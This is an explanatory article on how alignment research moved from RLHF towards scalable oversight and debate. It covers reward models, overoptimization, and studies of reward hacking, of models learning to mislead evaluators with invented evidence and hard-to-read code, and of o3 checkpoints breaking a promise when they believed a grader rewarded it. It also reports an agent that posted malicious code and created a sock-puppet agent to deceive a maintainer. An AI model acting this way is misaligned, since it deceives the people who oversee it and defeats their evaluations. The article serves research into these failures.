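# How alignment researchers moved from RLHF to oversight and interpretability

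## How RLHF works and who developed it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare pairs of the model's outputs, a second neural network learns to predict their choices, and further training steers the model towards outputs that the second network scores highly. Researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that the method could train modern neural networks affordably. A team at OpenAI applied it to language models between 2018 and 2020, and companies later used it to build assistants such as ChatGPT.

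Some of the researchers behind RLHF expected from the start that it would not be enough. The method relies on a person who can tell a good output from a bad one, and they foresaw that models would do work no person could judge unaided. They proposed ways to help people judge such work, an area now known as scalable oversight. Other safety researchers worked on interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally. By 2021 several people from both groups had left OpenAI, some to found new organizations.

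### Pretraining, post-training and alignment

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict it by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but a likely continuation of a question may be a wrong answer or another question. All training after this stage is called post-training.

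The simplest form of post-training continues to train the model on prediction, now using examples people have written of the task done properly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) lists weaknesses of this approach. The training objective does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as a slightly wrong synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce the poor examples in the data as well as the good ones. In RLHF, people instead judge the model's own outputs, so they can teach it to do things they could not demonstrate themselves, provided they can recognize success.

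The researchers who developed RLHF did so to help align AI systems. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who led much of the early work, said in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan that an AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what the people it works for want it to do. Those people may be its users or its developers. A highly competent assistant that works towards some other end is not aligned in this sense. Jan Leike, a DeepMind researcher who later moved to OpenAI, and his co-authors defined the problem slightly differently in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), as creating agents that behave as the user intends. An agent that tries to follow an instruction but misunderstands it could meet Christiano's definition but not Leike's. Christiano's definition sets a goal but doesn't provide a way to test whether a system meets it, because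 nobody has a precise account of what it means for a neural network to try to do something.

### The training procedure

Researchers call the model in training the policy. RLHF takes it through four steps, which developers can repeat as often as they like:

1. The policy produces two outputs, A and B, for the same prompt.
2. A person looks at both and picks the better one.
3. A separate network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give every output a number, its reward, with higher numbers for the outputs that people tend to pick.
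4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its outputs earn higher rewards.

Human raters compare outputs instead of grading them because grades proved unreliable. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Two good raters often used the scale differently, and ratings drifted during training as raters got used to better samples.

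In the third step, a formula turns a pair of rewards into a prediction about the person's choice:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. If A has a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.2, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability given to each choice. In the example, this value is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, so a surprising choice changes the network more than an expected one.

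Statisticians know the formula as the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. As with Elo ratings, only the differences between rewards matter. Adding 10 to every reward would leave every prediction unchanged, so developers have to choose a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues used the average reward of summaries written by people. A reward of 1.2 on its own therefore means only that people would probably choose the output over one with a lower reward, not that the output is good.

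The fourth step could simply maximize reward, but in language models the usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a prompt x and an output y, the policy receives

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to the output, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training has made some output 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the policy loses 0.3 from the reward for that output. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the penalty equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

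The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on and discourages it from repeating one high-scoring output. When Ziegler and colleagues ran the training without the penalty, a policy rewarded for cheerful writing produced nonsense, with runs of words such as "easily easily easily".

Another formula in the same paper shows how far a given β lets the policy move. The best possible policy gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). If the two outputs with rewards of 1.2 and 0.2 were equally likely under the starting model, the best policy with β at 0.5 produces the first about 7 times as often as the second. With β at 0.1, it produces the first about 22,000 times as often. A small β therefore makes the policy follow the reward model closely, even where the reward model is wrong.

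### From a 2015 proposal to robots and Atari games

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, dates his first post on the subject to 2015. His undated Arbital essay *Efficient feedback* describes the core of the method as an idea that had not yet been tried. Because a person cannot practically rate every answer a question-answering system gives during training, Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict the person's ratings and using it to train the system, with both processes running at the same time. He also noted that comparing answers has an advantage over scoring them, because a scoring scale needs constant adjustment as the system improves, while the same model of comparisons can stay in use.

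Learning a reward from human judgments and asking for comparisons both predate the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues. They wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as papers by Riad Akrour and co-authors from 2012 and 2014. Those papers dealt with small problems, such as continuous control with four degrees of freedom, and assumed that a reward was a simple combination of hand-coded features. It is fair to say that Christiano and colleagues developed RLHF only in the sense that they used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model and applied them to far harder tasks.

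Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went to OpenAI. He considered using a program to simulate human feedback in the first experiments. By his account, his manager, Dario Amodei, later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, convinced him that going straight to real people would be more compelling. The two had already worked on a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with Chris Olah, a researcher best known for interpretability. Olah is not an author of the 2017, 2019 or 2020 RLHF papers, so it is hard to describe his interpretability work as a move away from RLHF.

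Leike and two DeepMind colleagues joined OpenAI's project. The team trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the score. Instead, a person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. Meanwhile, the agent continued training and the reward model kept learning from the new choices.

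| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most games, mixed against training on the true score |
| Backflip by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Simulated "cheetah" moving on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
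| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | about 1,300 | Nearly level for much of the episode |

The backflip became the best-known result because nobody had a ready-made reward function for it. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), compared it with the backflip of a robot trained on a reward function that the researchers had spent two hours writing. That robot also flipped, but less elegantly. Training on human feedback could even work better than training on the true score. In Enduro, an agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, whereas the human raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, however, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

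These results are limited evidence about ordinary raters. Each result with real human feedback came from a single training run. The authors gave the feedback for two of the eight robot tasks and all three of the new behaviors, while contractors who did not know the algorithm gave the rest. The evidence on cost is stronger. An agent needed feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment, and a typical Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the US minimum wage. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, an objection that these experiments made much weaker.

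The same experiments produced early cases of reward hacking, in which a policy earns high reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the intended task. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only looked to the human evaluator as if it were grasping the object. OpenAI solved this problem by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to see. In Pong, one reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start of training. As a result, agents trained on it sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies never ended. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

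### Language models, 2018 to 2020

Christiano wanted to move to language models straight away. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, who worked on language models at OpenAI, built a prototype with an older type of network, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He planned to begin with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, a training game in which two models argue before a human judge. By Christiano's account, Irving was the more convinced of the two that this work should use language models. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune them. Christiano had hoped to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of that year, and to have a first prototype of amplification, his own proposal for helping the human judge, by the end of it. He later said both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

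The team published its first results in September 2019. Ziegler and colleagues, with Christiano and Irving as the last two authors, trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They showed raters four outputs at a time instead of two, to get more information from each prompt the raters read. For style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train the model. Raters preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% of the time for vivid description.

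Summarization went less well because the model learned what the raters rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. After 60,000 comparisons, raters preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. But the model had become what the researchers called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, and raters still liked it less than a simple program that copied the first three sentences. The instructions had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. Some raters probably also used copying as a quick check on accuracy. The researchers agreed with each other on which of four samples was best about 60% of the time, but they agreed with the hired raters less than half of the time.

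A programming error in the same project reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward trained the model to produce the text raters disliked most, while reversing the penalty kept that text fluent. Because the researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

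Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Its 2020 summarization paper, which names him as team lead, was largely an attempt to improve the data. Stiennon and colleagues trained the raters closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work throughout. On a sample of pairs, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The team also stopped collecting comparisons continuously during training, which had made errors hard to trace in 2019, and instead collected them in large batches between training runs. They did this for convenience, and researchers have since gone back to continuous updating. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update both the reward model and the language model as each new choice comes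 in, and report getting far more out of RLHF for a given amount of human data.

After training with the new procedure on 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from written examples. Part of the advantage came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred those of a 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time. The same models summarized news articles well without training on news.

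Part of the gain over training on written examples may come from better data rather than from RLHF itself, because the researchers could not afford to collect an equal number of high-quality human summaries for that method. RLHF also required thousands of hours of rating and, for the largest model, about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning, equivalent to running 320 graphics processors for a day.

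Stiennon and colleagues also measured the effect of optimizing a policy too strongly against a reward model. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for drifting from their starting point. The summaries improved at first. With further optimization, the predicted reward kept rising while people liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The final reward model was still biased toward longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

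Summaries of Reddit posts are easy to check, because anyone can read the post. The authors said they were particularly interested in tasks where people cannot easily evaluate the output, and suggested training AI systems to help with the evaluation. According to Christiano, part of the team began work on simple tasks of this kind, while another part took the summarization method into production and became a separate team, which Ryan Lowe came to lead. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical research, and Leike took over Christiano's team.

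## Why RLHF was expected to fail on tasks people cannot judge

The argument that RLHF would eventually fail has four premises:

1. RLHF rewards outputs that people approve of, whether or not those outputs are correct.
2. Approval and correctness separate as tasks outgrow the people judging them.
3. Optimization finds the gap, because an output that looks better than it is earns more reward than it should.
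4. A model may behave well only while someone is evaluating it.

If the first three hold, training on hard tasks makes a model more convincing without making it more reliable. The last is a separate problem that would remain even if evaluators never made a mistake. Christiano wrote in 2023 that he had held versions of both concerns since 2015. People find it hard to judge the consequences of an action, and a model that turned against its operators after training could do damage before anyone detected or corrected it.

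### Approval and correctness

Suppose a model can answer questions in two styles. In the honest style, it is right 60% of the time, and its mistakes are easy to spot. In the persuasive style, it is right only 40% of the time but gives a confident argument for every answer.

| | Honest style | Persuasive style |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60% | 40% |
| Right answers that evaluators approve | 90% | 95% |
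| Wrong answers that evaluators approve | 10% | 50% |
| Overall approval | 58% | 68% |

Suppose an honest style of answering is right 60% of the time, and evaluators approve 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. It earns approval 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time. A persuasive style is right only 40% of the time, but evaluators approve 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, so it earns approval 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 68% of the time. Training therefore favors the persuasive style, even though the evaluators want right answers and that style gives fewer of them.

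The formula for the best policy under a drift penalty shows how large the effect can be. If the reward is the approval rate, the two styles start out equally common and β is 0.05, the best policy uses the persuasive style e^(0.10/0.05), or about 7.4, times as often as the honest one. Approval rises from 63% to 67% while accuracy falls from 50% to 42%, so a developer who tracked only approval would see an improvement.

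With the other numbers fixed, the outcome depends on what share of the persuasive wrong answers evaluators accept. If they accept one-third, the two styles earn the same approval. If they accept less than that, training favors honesty, so evaluators don't have to catch every wrong answer. For example, help that cut the share they accept from 50% to 20% would lower approval of the persuasive style to 50%.

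A serious objection is that judging may stay easier than doing. Someone who cannot solve a sudoku can still check a finished one, and the evaluators in the 2017 experiments could recognize a backflip without knowing how to program it. If most valuable work is like this, people could supervise models far more capable than themselves. The objection is strong for tasks whose solutions are easy to verify, but weaker for tasks such as long-range policy advice, where a mistake may take years to show. Another problem with the objection is that RLHF selects for attempts that get past evaluators, and these may be much harder to judge than ordinary attempts.

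Developers can train a model without human ratings when a computer can check the result. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward might depend on whether a program the model writes passes a set of tests. This removes the human evaluator's errors, but the tests are still an imperfect measure, since a program can pass them all and still be wrong. No such automatic check exists for a research plan or a strategy memo.

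### How far a policy can exploit its reward model

In RLHF as practiced, the reward model predicts people's choices imperfectly, and people judge correctness imperfectly. Stiennon and colleagues had seen predicted reward keep rising while people liked the summaries less, which was an effect of errors in the reward model. Using human judgments to measure the full relationship between predicted reward and people's preferences would have been expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with another model.

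The three OpenAI researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller reward models, or proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For reinforcement learning, the curve followed the formula

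R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

where R is the gold score, with the starting policy at zero, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The constants a and b depend on the setup. Roughly, a reflects the early gains and b the damage that comes with further optimization.

The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a is 1 and b is 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7. At d = 7.4, the policy is no better than it was before training, and beyond that it is worse. The formula probably fails when d is very close to 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

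The researchers also tested best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The curve for this method was R(d) = d · (a − b · d). They chose this form from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, for example, the reward model learns to favor length, and a policy can then keep adding words past the point where they help. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so the decline came later. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The effect of the amount of data was too irregular to fit a simple formula, a problem that *Revisiting scaling laws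 for reward optimization* (2026) later studied.

Two findings are surprising. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same distance from the start, although one might expect a larger policy to exploit the same reward model faster. And the penalty for drifting, which developers had added partly to prevent overoptimization, only had the same effect as stopping the training early and did not produce a better policy at any given distance. Both results are tentative, because the team compared just two policy sizes and suspected that the effect of the penalty depends on other training settings.

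The same rise and fall appeared in newer methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the general shape has better support than the exact equation.

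These results can also count in favor of RLHF, because the true score improves before it gets worse and developers can delay the decline. If they replaced the reward model with one trained on fresh comparisons k times at equal intervals, the formula predicts an extra gain of b · d · ln k. In the example above, four rounds would add about 1.9 to the score at d = 2.7, more than doubling it. This assumes the constants stay the same from round to round, which the researchers did not test. On this view, overoptimization is an engineering problem that developers can manage by collecting more data and stopping near the peak.

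Gao and colleagues could see where performance peaked because the gold model supplied the true scores. A developer who relies on human evaluators can see only where their approval peaks, and if the evaluators are mistaken, accuracy may have started falling earlier. The paper's main stated limitation is that it measures the mismatch between the reward model and its labels but not between the labels and what people actually want.

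### Whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether real people's judgments are reliable. They chose two kinds of task for which they had the correct answers but their evaluators did not.

For question answering, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with one built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated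 with the human evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

The team then recruited 35 people from the freelancing site Upwork to judge the answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, and they did not know whether the model had produced it before or after RLHF.

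| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training on ratings of similar arguments, evaluators were wrong more often than chance.

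Wen and colleagues found several reasons why training made wrong answers harder to catch. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more believable and included, for example, statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research. Its arguments for a wrong answer were also consistent, whereas the original model's sometimes began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so evaluators had to depend on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full test set and the original's passed 58%, yet only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

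Students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort does not explain the errors. When the researchers used actual correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the harm came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

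The experiment used rushed evaluators to stand in for people judging work beyond their ability, and the two groups may fail in different ways. It does not show that the tasks were beyond human judgment, since people with no time limit supplied the correct answers to the reading questions. The programming result also depends on a simulated reward, although real people did the final judging. Still, the models were small and had no instructions to deceive anyone, and ordinary training was enough for them to gain more approval for work of the same quality by exploiting evaluators' weaknesses. The fact that judging is generally easier than doing is therefore less reassuring.

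### Whether a model behaves well only under evaluation

A perfect evaluator would remove the incentive to mislead, but developers still would not know why a model behaves well. One model might do what its developers want because training has given it that aim, while another might work out what the evaluator will reward and do that. As long as the evaluator rewards the right behavior, both models act the same way and earn the same reward, so training does not favor either. They could behave differently later, when nobody is evaluating them or when one has found a way around the evaluator.

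Researchers call the second pattern reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses two examples to distinguish it from reward hacking. A program that drives a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game is hacking its reward, though it has no concept of reward. A coding model seeks reward without hacking it when it expects to be caught cheating on its tests and refrains for that reason.

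A model can seek reward and still behave well, so watching its behavior is not enough to detect reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Any difference in behavior between the copies showed how much the model's behavior depended on its beliefs about the grader.

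Telling the model about the grader in a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognize such a prompt as a test. In one example from the study, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so.

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In the central test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a checkpoint from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

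A second set of experiments used harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the results changed relatively little during training. This suggests that training had made the model more responsive to its grader, not just easier to influence with invented documents. Training a different OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests also raised its responsiveness to the grader from 33 to 86 points.

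Højmark and colleagues did not study the o3 that OpenAI released, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The run was also not RLHF in the narrow sense, so the study bears more directly on training models to maximize reward in general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This kind of training therefore does not always produce reward-seeking, and it is not yet known why the effect appears in some runs and not in others.

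Varied training may encourage reward-seeking because working out what the grader wants can help a model in every training environment, while a trick specific to one environment gets no reward in the others. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed this idea mathematically in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

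The underlying mathematics resembles natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it says that

change in a trait's average level = Cov(trait, fitness) / average fitness

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly the trait and success go together. In training, reward plays the part of fitness. Consider the honest and persuasive styles again, each used half the time. The covariance between persuasiveness and approval is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.025, and average approval is 0.63. If each round of training made a style more common in proportion to its approval, the persuasive style would grow from 50% to about 54% of answers in one round. The reward does not have to mention persuasion for this to happen. In a small simulated policy, the paper's researchers likewise gave no reward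 for a trait, and it spread or declined according to whether it went along with actions that did earn reward.

The mathematics does not determine which trait will correlate most strongly with reward, and that trait could be a good one. The main objection to the fear that models behave well only under evaluation is that good behavior may generalize. A model that has learned to be truthful in thousands of situations may also be truthful in the next one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk, and found that training on good behavior in one domain improved alignment in unrelated ones. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which analyzes reward-seeking and related motives as a threat, also considers it "far from certain" that they will arise. It describes inoculation prompting,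 which reduces the conflict between what training rewards and what developers intend, as one way to let well-intentioned models earn nearly as much reward as reward-seekers.

How reassuring such results are depends on how researchers measure generalization. A model that seeks reward will do well on an alignment test if it recognizes the test, so a higher score could mean that the model has better aims or that it understands tests better. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. Experiments that change a model's beliefs about its grader can help separate the two explanations, and running them on models trained for beneficial traits would be a good next test.

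### Whether the failure comes only well past human level

Even someone who accepts all four premises can ask when they begin to matter. In his 2023 defense of his work on RLHF, Christiano called the timing of the difficulties one of the weak links in the argument that the whole approach was impractical. He wrote that almost all the arguments applied only after AI reached human level, and that it wasn't clear how far after. If RLHF with modest improvements worked until then, he argued, AI systems could take over much of the remaining alignment research.

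He was also unconvinced by confident predictions that models would fake good behavior despite simple countermeasures. He thought the existing arguments made this plausible but did not justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%. He also thought critics had not ruled out fundamental improvements to RLHF, such as giving human evaluators help from AI.

Later experimental evidence on timing is mixed. Wen and colleagues got misleading answers from models far below human level, so the failure begins once evaluators cannot check a model's output carefully enough, even if the model has not surpassed every expert. But these failures can be fixed, since more time or a better test set would have exposed most of the errors. Christiano's point about timing concerns the more dangerous case, in which no available evaluator could find the mistake.

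By September 2026, Christiano had become much more worried. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) observes that developers use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to maximize reward. This training might lead agents to pursue goals that are merely correlated with reward, and in the process to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. He had long considered this a theoretical possibility, and he now thinks public evidence from recent incidents makes it more than that.

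In November, he described one incident at a lecture in Toronto, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. When a human maintainer obstructed it, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. The incident shows that an agent can deceive a person who obstructs its task, but not whether the agent was after reward, completing the task or something else. It is therefore weaker evidence about motives than the experiments on o3.

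The statement also weakens the objection about timing. Christiano thinks AI could fully automate AI research within several months to several years. The six months after that could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In that case, a failure that appears only well past human level might still arrive soon, and developers would have little time to learn from milder versions of it. Christiano put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. Two months before his more alarming-sounding remark in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, he had put the chance at about one in seven.

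## Debate between models before a weaker judge

In debate, two models argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do or reasons less well, and training rewards the model that wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for questions that people cannot judge directly. Each model is rewarded for pointing out flaws in its opponent's answer that an evaluator in ordinary RLHF would have to find alone.

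### The rules and the central assumption

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Two models see the same question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. One model's gain is the other's loss, so each learns to maximize its chance of winning.

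Both debaters can be copies of one network that learns by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go. After training, developers can use the model's opening answer without running a debate.

The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, a model that lies will usually lose to an opponent that exposes it, so the best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly. Otherwise, training rewards skilled lying. Irving and his co-authors treated the assumption as something to test in each setting, not as a general truth.

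"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and he wins if Alice has no answer to that.

The judge's opinion changed twice, which is why the debate should continue until neither side expects to change it again. The debaters followed a single line of argument rather than listing every consideration, such as beaches or the weather in February. A debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had switched to Hawaii, she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska. Irving and his co-authors compared debate to a game of Go. A novice cannot evaluate the moves of two professionals but can count the score at the end, and the result is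 evidence about which player chose better moves.

### What a limited judge could decide in theory

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a rough idea of how much a judge could gain from debate. Suppose the judge is a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. The debaters are assumed to have unlimited computing power and to play perfectly.

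| Procedure | When the answer is yes | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | H(q) | P |
| A model answers and the judge checks | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| A second model replies before the judge decides | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| The models alternate for polynomially many moves | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

Here ∃x means that some statement x exists, and ∀y means that the condition holds for every reply y. In the third row, therefore, Alice wins if she can say something to which Bob has no good reply. RLHF corresponds to the second row because the judge must be able to check the model's answers. PSPACE, in the last row, contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger.

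Counting prime numbers shows how alternating moves help. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to split her total, so she says that four are between 1 and 8 and three are between 9 and 16. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Only 11 and 13 are prime in that range, so at least one of her next two counts must also be wrong. After four splits, she is left claiming that a single number, such as 15, is prime. The judge only has to add up the counts and check that number. Each doubling of the range adds one split, so a claim about all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) takes 100 splits.

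The judge can also decide a debate without reading all of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a debate about the output of a circuit, a network of simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice and checks that operation's output against its two inputs. For a circuit with s operations, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million operations.

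Irving and his co-authors called their result an analogy. People do not judge as consistently as a program, and no real model has unlimited computing power.

### The test on handwritten digits

The 2018 experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small network trained to recognize digits from a few pixels chosen at random. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

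In the debate version, two players saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which then picked the more likely of the two digits. The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

The two sets of figures are not fully comparable, because the judge in the debate compared two digits while the judge looking at random pixels had to choose among ten. However, the researchers credited the honest player with a win only if it beat all nine possible lies. In a stricter version, the liar did not have to name a digit and won whenever the judge picked a wrong one. The honest player still won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

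The debaters chose pixels with a search algorithm and did not learn, so the experiment tested the game but not whether training would find good strategies. It also gave the debaters more information than the judge, not better reasoning. The difference between these two advantages later mattered in experiments with language models.

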